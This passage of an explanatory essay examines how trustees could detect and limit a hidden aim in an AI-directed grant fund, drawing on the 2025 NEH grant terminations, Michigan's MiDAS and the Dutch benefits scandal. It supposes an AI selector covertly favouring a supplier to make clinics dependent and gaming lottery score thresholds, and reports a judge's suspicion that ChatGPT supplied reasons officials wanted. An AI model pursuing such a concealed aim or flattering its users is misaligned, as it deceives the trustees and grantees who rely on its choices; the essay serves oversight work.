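Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict correction in 1995, which limits the expected share of findings that are false instead of the chance of making any false finding. For each trait, reviewers calculate the probability that chance would produce a count at least as high as the one observed, then rank the traits from lowest probability to highest. Each trait's cut-off is its rank divided by the number of traits, times the share of false findings the reviewers will accept. With 1,000 traits and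 a limit of 10 per cent, the cut-off is 0.0001 for the first trait and 0.001 for the tenth. Reviewers find the last trait in the ranking whose probability is at or below its cut-off, and flag that trait and all those ranked before it.

Reviewers can also search one year's grants freely and test what they find on the next year's. Only about three of the roughly 50 traits that reach 70 by chance in the first year will reach it again in the second.

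These corrections only guard against patterns that arise by chance. A preference for polished proposals is a real pattern, so it will pass all of them. Naming an aim in advance also helps little unless reviewers define it clearly enough to agree on which grants serve it.

### The 2025 humanities grant terminations

In 2025 US officials used ChatGPT to look for a suspected purpose in grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, had already awarded. Their own aim was public, since executive orders in January had told agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and another in February had told them to cut spending. The case is therefore evidence about how a review of grants can go wrong, but not about whether anyone can detect an aim that a selector conceals.

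The fullest account is *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), written by the federal judge who heard the case. The agency's staff first rated every grant made since January 2021 for its connection with DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, then took over the review. Neither had any experience of government, grantmaking or judging humanities projects.

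Fox used ChatGPT on grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He submitted 1,162 short descriptions, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a filing from one of the groups that sued. For each, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The response had to begin with yes or no and explain the answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

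Asking whether something relates "at all" to an undefined idea encourages a yes. ChatGPT said yes to a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, a project to recover ancient Jewish writings with special imaging, and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. It also said yes to a plan for digitising books with movable flaps, on the grounds that filling a gap in digitisation promotes inclusivity. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* adds a whaling site and recordings of Boston Pops concerts to the judge's examples of cancelled projects with irrelevant rationales. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied reasons to cancel grants because it inferred that the officials wanted them. Nobody tested this, and the vague question could explain the answers just as well.

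Fox had also searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", though he says he later discarded that list. He ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual", as the Constitutional Accountability Center points out in *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. Reviewers who name their suspicions in advance can still choose a one-sided set.

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings to produce a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. He and Cavanaugh then reviewed roughly 400 other grants from the Biden administration and marked them for cancellation unless they suited the new administration's priorities. In all, they listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and spared about 40. The total includes grants that staff had flagged and grants that nobody had linked to DEI, so it is not a count of ChatGPT's mistakes. Nobody can calculate ChatGPT's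 error rate either, because without a definition of DEI there are no correct answers to compare with its own.

On 1 April 2025 the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, tried to stop some of the mistakes by recommending that it keep grants whose stated rationale showed no connection with DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that some made no sense.

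### The ruling and the appeal

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional. They violated the First Amendment by penalising grantees for their viewpoints and their perceived association with the previous administration, and the right to equal protection by singling out projects about particular races, religions and sexes. McMahon also found that DOGE, which had made the decisions, had no legal authority over the grants.

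The government argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's directives, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). It also suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, had classified the grants by viewpoint. Judge McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted in SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*. A more accurate program would not have made the terminations lawful, because she objected to cancelling grants for their viewpoint at all. A private fund has more freedom to choose which views it supports, but its trustees would be just as responsible for what their software did.

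The court ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but did not require it to pay immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The Authors Guild (2026) explains that claims for money owed belong in a different court. Veltman (2026) reported for NPR in *NEH announces $41M in new grants* that in July it was still unclear when grantees would be paid.

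The ruling may not be final. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry for *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

### Automated accusations in Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency provides an error rate. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a program called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. The program treated mismatches between employers' and claimants' records as signs of fraud. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and treated those who didn't reply as guilty.

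Michigan later reviewed 40,195 cases that the program had decided alone and found that 85 per cent of the accusations were wrong. In another 22,589 cases, where staff had played some part, 44 per cent were wrong. Staff involvement may explain the lower error rate, but those cases may also have been different to begin with. The state had demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the disputed sum, and had seized wages and tax refunds. Some of the accused went bankrupt. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

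Dutch tax officials wrongly accused more than 20,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The tax authority also used a risk-scoring program that for years counted a lack of Dutch nationality against applicants. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Both systems judged people who had claimed money for themselves. If an AI-directed fund has a hidden aim, the aim belongs to the AI, and the clinics that received its grants may know nothing about it. Cutting off their money would punish them even when the alarm is correct.

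### What an alarm does to grantees and reviewers

A court can restore money more easily than lost time. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian among the humanities plaintiffs, had a $60,000 grant that barred him from teaching, and he lost the remaining payments five months before the grant was due to end. Others had arranged unpaid leave or turned down other fellowships.

Organisations may lose staff while they wait for cancelled funding to be restored. The US Department of Agriculture ended nearly 50 projects, worth almost $300 million, that helped farmers get land and loans. WYSO's *Second lawsuit against USDA restores funding to 24 projects* (2026) quotes a lawyer for the grantees who says officials found the projects by keyword search, but the department cited excessive spending and poor results. A judge has ordered the department to restore $127 million to 24 groups while the case continues,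 but some staff who advised farmers had already lost their jobs.

A freeze can be as damaging as a termination. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency froze $20 billion in climate grants, citing possible fraud and its new priorities. An appeals court restored an order against the agency in August 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump's EPA was wrong to terminate billions in climate grants* (2026). By then one group that had been awarded $2 billion had shrunk to two employees, and others had laid off staff, according to Herald Business' *US appeals court rules Trump administration likely broke law*. The court objected to ending grants over a policy disagreement, so its decision did not settle whether the suspicion of fraud was a false alarm, but the staff would have lost their jobs either way.

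An accusation can also do harm after the investigation ends. If reviewers announce that an AI may be using a clinic to help a supplier, local donors may avoid the clinic even after the reviewers find nothing wrong. The supplier could lose customers too, even though it only sold software.

Grantees who fear false alarms have a reason to avoid unusual work. An honest organisation with a 5 per cent chance of being flagged each year has a 40 per cent chance of at least one flag in ten years, if the years are independent. A rural telemedicine charity might drop a useful partner because the two share directors, or abandon a project that no other funder supports. As more grantees avoid unusual work, those that still do it will stand out more, and reviewers will flag them more often. It is not known how many grantees would react this way.

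False alarms can also make a test less effective in practice, even though its error rates stay the same, because reviewers may stop taking its flags seriously. When only 15 per cent of flags are right, there is a 19 per cent chance that the first ten a reviewer investigates will all be false. If the reviewer then examines only half of the flags, the number of hidden aims caught falls from 9 to about 4.5.

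The four methods tend to raise different false alarms, and some take much less effort to check than others. The comparison below is based on how each method works, since nobody has measured this effort for AI-directed funds.

| Method | Typical false alarm | Who mainly bears the cost | How cheaply reviewers can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reconstruction | A bias towards polished prose looks like a wish to help the supplier | The fund, if trustees suspend an honest AI | Cheaply, if they can rerun the AI on rewritten applications |
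| Comparison portfolios | An honest but unusual strategy looks like a tilt | The fund and the field its strategy favours | Cheaply with AI selectors; a human panel may need weeks |
| Effect tracing | Unrelated grants happen to benefit the same company | Reviewers, who may spend months on it, and the company | Expensively, because they must also trace an honest panel's grants |
| Anomaly detection on funding graphs | Specialists who share directors look like a coordinated group | Grantees that reviewers investigate | Cheaply for one grantee, expensively for hundreds |

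### When an alarm justifies action

Missing a hidden aim has a cost too. Let *p* be the probability that the fund has a hidden aim, given all the evidence. Let *B* be the harm that acting would avert if the aim is real, and *C* the harm that acting would do if the fund is innocent. On average, acting gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. Trustees should act when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

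The threshold depends on what the trustees plan to do. Suppose a hidden aim would cause $30 million of harm, and an independent review costs $1 million and has an 80 per cent chance of preventing it. If the aim is real, the review saves an average of $24 million, or $23 million after its cost. If there is no hidden aim, the trustees lose $1 million. The review is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the aim is real, is above 1/24, or about 4 per cent.

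Freezing the fund for a year would certainly prevent the harm, but it would cost clinics and patients $10 million in layoffs and postponed care, whether or not the AI is honest. The freeze saves a net $20 million if the aim is real and loses $10 million if it is not, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 33 per cent. A flag that is right 15 per cent of the time justifies the review but not the freeze.

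The planned response also determines how strict the test should be. Suppose trustees of the 1,000 funds can choose between the original test and a stricter one that catches 60 per cent of hidden aims and flags only 1 per cent of honest funds. Compared with doing nothing, the results would be:

| Test | Correct flags | False flags | If every flag leads to a review | If every flag leads to a freeze |
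|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 49.5 | Gain of $158 million | Loss of $315 million |
| Stricter | 6 | 9.9 | Gain of $128 million | Gain of $21 million |

If a flag leads only to a review, the original test is better even though most of its flags are wrong, because a missed hidden aim costs far more than a wasted review. If it leads to a freeze, the stricter test is better. These results assume that 10 of the 1,000 funds have a hidden aim. If only one does, about 2 per cent of the original test's flags are right, and even reviewing them costs more than it saves.

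Trustees may set the threshold too low if they count only their own losses. The fund pays for a review, but a freeze mainly harms clinics and patients. In the humanities case, the scholars lost income but the officials who chose the grants to cancel did not. *C* should include everyone's losses, including those that are hard to price, such as a damaged reputation.

The rule also gives extreme answers when the possible harm is very large. If a hidden aim could do $30 billion of harm, the threshold for a freeze that costs $10 million falls to about 0.03 per cent. A 1 per cent base rate is well above that, so trustees following the rule would freeze every fund before anyone had looked at a grant. Trustees who believed that so much was at stake would have good reason not to let an AI choose the grants at all.

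## How a review procedure could combine the methods

No funder is known to have combined the four methods, so any combined procedure is still a proposal. Funders and researchers have tried some of its parts separately. Stanford Impact Labs reran past funding rounds with AI, several research funders award some grants by lottery, and researchers have changed one trait in an application to see whether a model's decision changes.

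### Four stages, cheapest first

The proposed procedure has four stages:

1. A program screens every portfolio. It counts grants by traits that reviewers named in advance, and searches the funding graph for unusual patterns.
2. Reviewers produce comparison portfolios for the funds that stand out.
3. They trace effects in the few funds that still look odd.
4. People decide whether to impose a sanction.

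The table follows 1,000 funds, 10 of which have a hidden aim, through the first three stages. The error rates and prices are assumptions, and the calculation treats errors at different stages as independent.

| Stage | Hidden aims caught | Honest funds flagged | Hidden-aim funds still suspected | Honest funds still suspected | Cost per fund checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 95% | 20% | 9.5 | 198 | $2,000 |
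| Comparison portfolios | 85% | 10% | 8.1 | 20 | $50,000 |
| Effect tracing | 70% | 10% | 5.7 | 2 | $500,000 |

The three stages cost about $26 million, or $26,000 per fund. If a fund stays under suspicion only by failing every check, the order of the checks doesn't change which funds remain under suspicion. Starting with effect tracing, however, would raise the cost to more than $500 million.

Each stage also makes a suspicion more reliable. Of the funds still suspected after screening, about 5 per cent have a hidden aim. This rises to 29 per cent after the comparison and 74 per cent after tracing. On the earlier figures, freezing a fund for a year is worthwhile only if the probability of a hidden aim is above 33 per cent, so trustees should not consider a freeze until reviewers have traced the effects.

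The drawback is that the three stages together miss more than four of the ten hidden aims. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, warn that when a first medical test misses a disease, the patient never gets the better test that follows. Screening should therefore flag funds even on weak evidence. It will probably still pass a fund whose hidden aim needs only one decisive grant, such as the one for the record format. Reviewers could send the largest and least reversible grants straight to effect tracing. They would also need to trace a random sample of the funds that passed screening to learn how much it misses.

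In the last stage, human reviewers should read the applications, which the officials who cancelled the humanities grants did not do. The reviewers should hear from the grantees and ask one of themselves to argue for the best innocent explanation. If an irreversible payment is due during the review, they can delay it without freezing the fund.

### When a second check lowers false alarms

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checks wrongly flag honest funds at rates *a* and *b*, and their false alarms have a correlation of ρ. The share of honest funds that both flag is

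*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

If screening wrongly flags 20 per cent of honest funds and comparison portfolios wrongly flag 10 per cent, both methods would flag 2 per cent of honest funds when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, and 8 per cent when ρ is 0.5. The higher correlation would leave 79 honest funds under suspicion after the comparison instead of 20. Even if effect tracing then made independent errors, only 42 per cent of the final suspicions would be correct.

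False alarms will be correlated if the checks share data or assumptions. If clinics in the same chain apply together but reviewers treat each application as separate, both the screening count and the comparison will make the result look more surprising than it is. An honest strategy of funding early diagnosis could by itself fail three checks, because it produces many grants linked to the supplier, differs from the comparison portfolios and benefits the supplier. Reviewers should therefore choose each new check so that it can rule out the innocent explanation the last one left open.

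AI models can also introduce shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the same models choose the comparison portfolios and forecast the grants' effects, both stages may contain the same mistake.

Requiring two checks to agree can also miss real cases. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of two Covid tests, one for antibodies and one for the virus. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the virus test may be negative, so a doctor who requires both to be positive will miss infections. A fund's tilt is visible in its first year, but clinics may not become dependent until the fifth. Reviewers who trace effects early should therefore accept a well-supported forecast of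 dependence instead of waiting for it to happen.

### Records to keep from the first day

US law requires private foundations to publish some of what reviewers would need. Their annual returns must list every grant with its amount, recipient and purpose, according to the regulation on FindLaw. Foundations must also disclose any relationship between an individual who receives a grant and the foundation's managers or main donors. The regulation does not require them to report rejected applications or their reasons for choosing a recipient.

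| Record | Why reviewers need it | In a foundation's list of grants? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient, amount and purpose of each grant | To count traits and map payments | Yes |
| A stated aim precise enough to test | To work out what an honest selector would choose | No |
| All applications, including rejected ones | To make comparison portfolios and rerun the choice | No |
| Reasons written at the time | To check later explanations | No |
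| Model version, settings and prompts | To rerun the same selector | No |

An aim such as "improve rural health care" is too vague to test, because reviewers can't use it to decide whether a scan reader is better than a dental van. If they instead ranked projects by patients treated per dollar, with double weight for counties without a hospital, two reviewers could reach similar answers. The fund must also save the AI's reasons at the time of each choice, since an explanation written after an accusation may be tailored to answer it.

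Donor-advised funds disclose much less. Such a fund is an account at a charity, called the sponsor, which almost always follows the donor's advice on grants. The sponsor reports how many funds it holds and their total assets, contributions and grants, according to the Council on Foundations' *Tax Reporting for Organizations that Hold Donor-Advised Funds*. It also names the recipients, but Flannery and Mittendorf (2025) explain in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?* that the sponsor need not say which fund paid them. If an AI directed one of a sponsor's 5,000 accounts, outsiders could not tell its grants from the rest.

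A private foundation can also send money through a donor-advised fund and list only the fund's sponsor as the recipient. Flannery and Mittendorf found that sponsors that got more of their money from foundations gave a larger share to politically engaged charities. This is consistent with a wish for secrecy but does not prove one. In *Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding*, the US Treasury promises clearer reporting of government grants, contracts and fiscal sponsorship, in which one charity hosts another's project, but does not mention donor-advised funds. An AI-directed fund will therefore have to keep most of the necessary records voluntarily.

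### Rerunning the choice with one trait changed

With those records, reviewers can change one trait in an application and see whether the AI changes its decision. Researchers have long tested employers this way with fictional résumés, but they cannot send one employer the same résumé twice without giving the experiment away. A model that keeps no memory between requests cannot notice the repetition. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o-mini the same ten scientific papers under different author names and universities and collected 402,500 responses. In every field, the model gave papers lower quality scores when they were attributed to less prestigious universities.

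*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automates the search for traits that influence a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. An AI reads 30 applications and proposes traits that might matter. For each trait, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the trait and one without. The method then compares how often the decision flips in each direction, drops traits that the model cites in its reasoning, and corrects for the number of traits tested.

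The researchers tested this method by secretly instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain traits. The method detected 85 per cent of these planted biases. It also found biases nobody had planted in models that screened job, loan and university applications. In hiring, most of these unplanted biases changed the acceptance rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. A shift of 5 points across the supplier's 300 applications would amount to 15 grants.

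The method can't find a trait that the AI never proposes, and rewriting an application may change more than one trait. Arcuschin and colleagues treat a flagged trait as something to investigate, not as proof of discrimination. The model may also recognise an application it has seen before. After Howell and colleagues removed the names from the ten papers in their study, GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of them, so the researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts as well.

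SMU DataArts, which collects data on arts organisations, suggests that funders try similar tests with fictional applications, but does not report that any funder has done so. The rural health fund could replace the supplier's name and product with a rival's name and equally good product in a random half of the 300 applications, then rerun the selection. If the name made no difference, the AI would fund about the same number of applications from each half. Suppose it funds 40 with the supplier's name and 30 with the rival's. A single result like this is only 1.4 standard deviations from an even split, but an average gap of ten over 20 reruns, each with a new random half, would be about six standard deviations from one.

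This evidence is stronger than a comparison portfolio because the plans are the same under both names, so merit cannot explain the gap. Based on Stanford Impact Labs' figures, each rerun would cost about $3,000, or $60,000 for 20, if the cost rises in proportion to the number of applications. Reviewers can also vary the budget and the applicant pool in these reruns to help distinguish aims that lead to the same choices. They would still have to find out whether the AI favors the supplier to make clinics depend on it or because it treats a familiar brand as more reliable.

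### Caps on what one beneficiary can gain

Trustees can also limit the harm from a hidden aim, whether or not reviewers detect it. A cap of 70 grants for projects that install any one company's product would limit the AI's excess to about 10. An honest selector would exceed the cap by chance about once in 30 tries. But the cap would block an honest early-diagnosis strategy that funded 90 such projects, unless the trustees approved an exception.

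A cap on the number of grants also fails if a few have unusually large effects, as the district hospitals do. Trustees could instead cap the number of clinics that come to depend on one company, though they would have to rely on forecasts. The cap should count companies with the same owner together, or the AI could stay under it by spreading the clinics among them. No known study has tested such caps against a hidden aim.

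### What funders have found with lotteries

A lottery takes some decisions away from the selector. In most funding lotteries, reviewers first decide which proposals are good enough, and a random draw then picks among them. The Swiss National Science Foundation limits the draw to proposals it cannot confidently place above or below the funding line, as Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) explain in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*.

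The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery for small grants since 2022. About 60 per cent of applicants qualify for the draw. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70 per cent. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage won 17 per cent of awards, up from 11 per cent, but their share of applications also rose, from 13 to 19 per cent. Most of the change in awards therefore came from who applied rather than from the draw. The academy's head told Times Higher Education that rejected applicants also accept the result more readily.

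The Austrian Science Fund's programme for risky research provides evidence that a lottery can weaken a selector's habits. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that applicants' past citations mattered less than in the fund's conventional programme, while signs of novelty mattered more. The results of the funded projects also varied more. However, the programme also hides applicants' names and asks for unusual ideas, so the lottery may not explain all of the difference.

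Lotteries can lower quality. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested ways of choosing a few more papers from 10,625 that a computer science conference had rejected. Choosing by reviewers' average score produced more highly cited papers than choosing at random. But this lottery drew from all the rejected papers, and a lottery among nearly equal proposals should lower quality less. Reviewers often can't tell such proposals apart anyway. Wang cites an Australian analysis in which 59 per cent of funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded with different reviewers.

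*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a funder with a complete and correct statistical model of quality gains nothing on average from a lottery. Trustees of an AI-directed fund still have a reason to use one, because they do not fully trust the selector.

That selector could still influence the draw through its scores. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that in the usual designs, changing one review by one point can change a proposal's chance by more than 0.3. An AI could exploit this by lifting a favoured proposal just over the threshold. They propose a graded lottery in which a proposal with score *u* wins with probability

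*p* = min(1, max(0, *wu* + *b*)).

The funder sets the slope *w*, and a computer adjusts *b* so that the proposals' probabilities of funding add up to the number of grants. With a gentle slope, a small change in a proposal's score changes its probability only slightly. In one example with four proposals and two grants, the probabilities are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

### Drawing half the grants at random

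Suppose a human panel finds that 500 of the rural health fund's applications deserve funding, and 150 of those involve the supplier. A computer splits the 500 at random into two lists of 250, each with about 75 applications that involve the supplier. The AI chooses 100 grants from one list, and the computer draws 100 from the other.

With the lottery, the AI can choose at most about 75 of the supplier's projects, and the draw adds about 30, for a total of 105. Without the lottery, the AI could have funded 150. An honest selector would fund about 60 either way, so the lottery halves the largest possible excess, from 90 to 45. The lottery works only if the AI does not decide who qualifies. If the AI could put all 300 of the supplier's applications on the list of 500, even a fair draw would give the supplier 60 per cent of the grants.

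The draw also lets reviewers make a fair comparison, because the two lists differ only by chance. If the AI favours the supplier's clinics because they treat patients better, its 100 grants should improve health more than the 100 random ones. If its grants improve health no more than the random ones but leave more clinics dependent on the supplier, merit is a poor explanation for the AI's preference.

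Reviewers can also compare the 100 applicants who won the draw with the 150 who lost it. The losers' results indicate what would have happened without the grants, which effect tracing otherwise has to estimate. Suppose 30 of the winners and 15 of the losers depend on the supplier three years later. The grants then raised dependence by about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, used a New Zealand health research lottery in this way to compare the output of 88 funded and unfunded researchers.

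The lottery makes a tilt harder to detect from the count alone. Without the lottery, an AI that gives the supplier 40 per cent of its grants would give it 80 of 200 grants, which is 4 standard deviations above the expected number for this list. With the lottery, it would give the supplier 40 of 100, which is 2.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

### Who should review the fund

The fund's board knows best what the fund is meant to achieve, including any unpublished strategy, and can see every record. But the board chose the AI and may not want to discover that it chose badly. An outside auditor has less reason to protect that choice, unless the board can dismiss the auditor for reporting bad news. Donors could prevent such a dismissal by appointing the auditor for a fixed term.

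A regulator can demand records that a fund would prefer to keep private. But Flannery and Mittendorf call US tax audit rates for charities "notoriously low", and the humanities terminations showed that officials can use a review to punish views they dislike.

Running other AI models costs little enough that they could screen every fund, but their agreement is weak evidence because they often make the same mistakes. More capable models may not solve this problem, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve.

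AI reviewers may also share the selector's biases. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that they overrate papers written by AI, so a second model might not flag the first model's preference for applications the supplier drafted with a chatbot. A model from the same company might also share a hidden aim that emerged in training.

AI models could reasonably screen the portfolios, an outside auditor could make the comparisons and trace effects, and the board could decide on sanctions. People should spot-check the AI screening, as jurors spot-check Deep Funding's allocations. If the auditor and the board disagree about a serious case, the donors or a regulator could hear both sides.

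### Protecting applicants' privacy

Full application records contain business plans, staff details and sometimes patient data, and rejected applicants gain nothing from having these exposed. The fund could publish its grants and the totals for each trait in the applicant pool, and show the applications only to an auditor bound by confidentiality. Sending applications to outside AI services adds a risk, because funders told DORA that many of these services operate under foreign legal frameworks. Running the models on the fund's own computers would avoid this risk but rule out some of the best models.

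Stanford Impact Labs lets applicants opt out of AI review. A fund that does the same should record how many opt out and which traits they have, because their absence could skew the comparison.

### Whether close review defeats the purpose of delegation

Trustees delegate to save time and money, so an AI that needs heavy supervision may not be worth using. This objection is strong for small funds. Stanford Impact Labs' system saved about $2,800 on a round of more than 70 proposals, far less than the assumed $50,000 cost of a set of comparison portfolios. A small fund could have the AI rank proposals and leave the choice to people who read them all.

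For the $50 million rural health fund, an average review cost of $26,000 is about 0.05 per cent of the money it gives away. Most of the checks happen after the AI has chosen, so they need not slow down ordinary grants.

Trustees can reserve their time for large or irreversible grants. In the rural health fund, people might decide on the ten district hospitals, the record format and any project with a long contract, and leave the AI perhaps 180 of the 200 grants. They would also need to see the alternatives the AI rejected, or it could effectively make the choice through its shortlist. Human decisions would help guard against an aim pursued through these few grants, which counting is least likely to detect. If the AI instead pursued its aim through many small grants, reviewers could detect the tilt by counting.

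Manifund, a charity that gives individuals budgets to distribute, already delegates grants under a similar arrangement. It publishes each grant with the grantmaker's reasons. It can veto any grant but mostly defers to the grantmaker, and it reviews grants people make to their own projects more closely. It sends grants unsuited to publication to other funders. Delegation can therefore coexist with a public record and a veto, though Manifund's grantmakers are people with reputations to protect.

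The objection is hardest to answer when trustees use an AI because none of them can judge the projects, as might happen with a fund for advanced mathematics. They could not tell a strange but brilliant choice from a self-serving one, and outside experts might do little better. Such a fund would have to rely more on caps, lotteries and swapped-trait reruns, which require less judgement of each project's merit.
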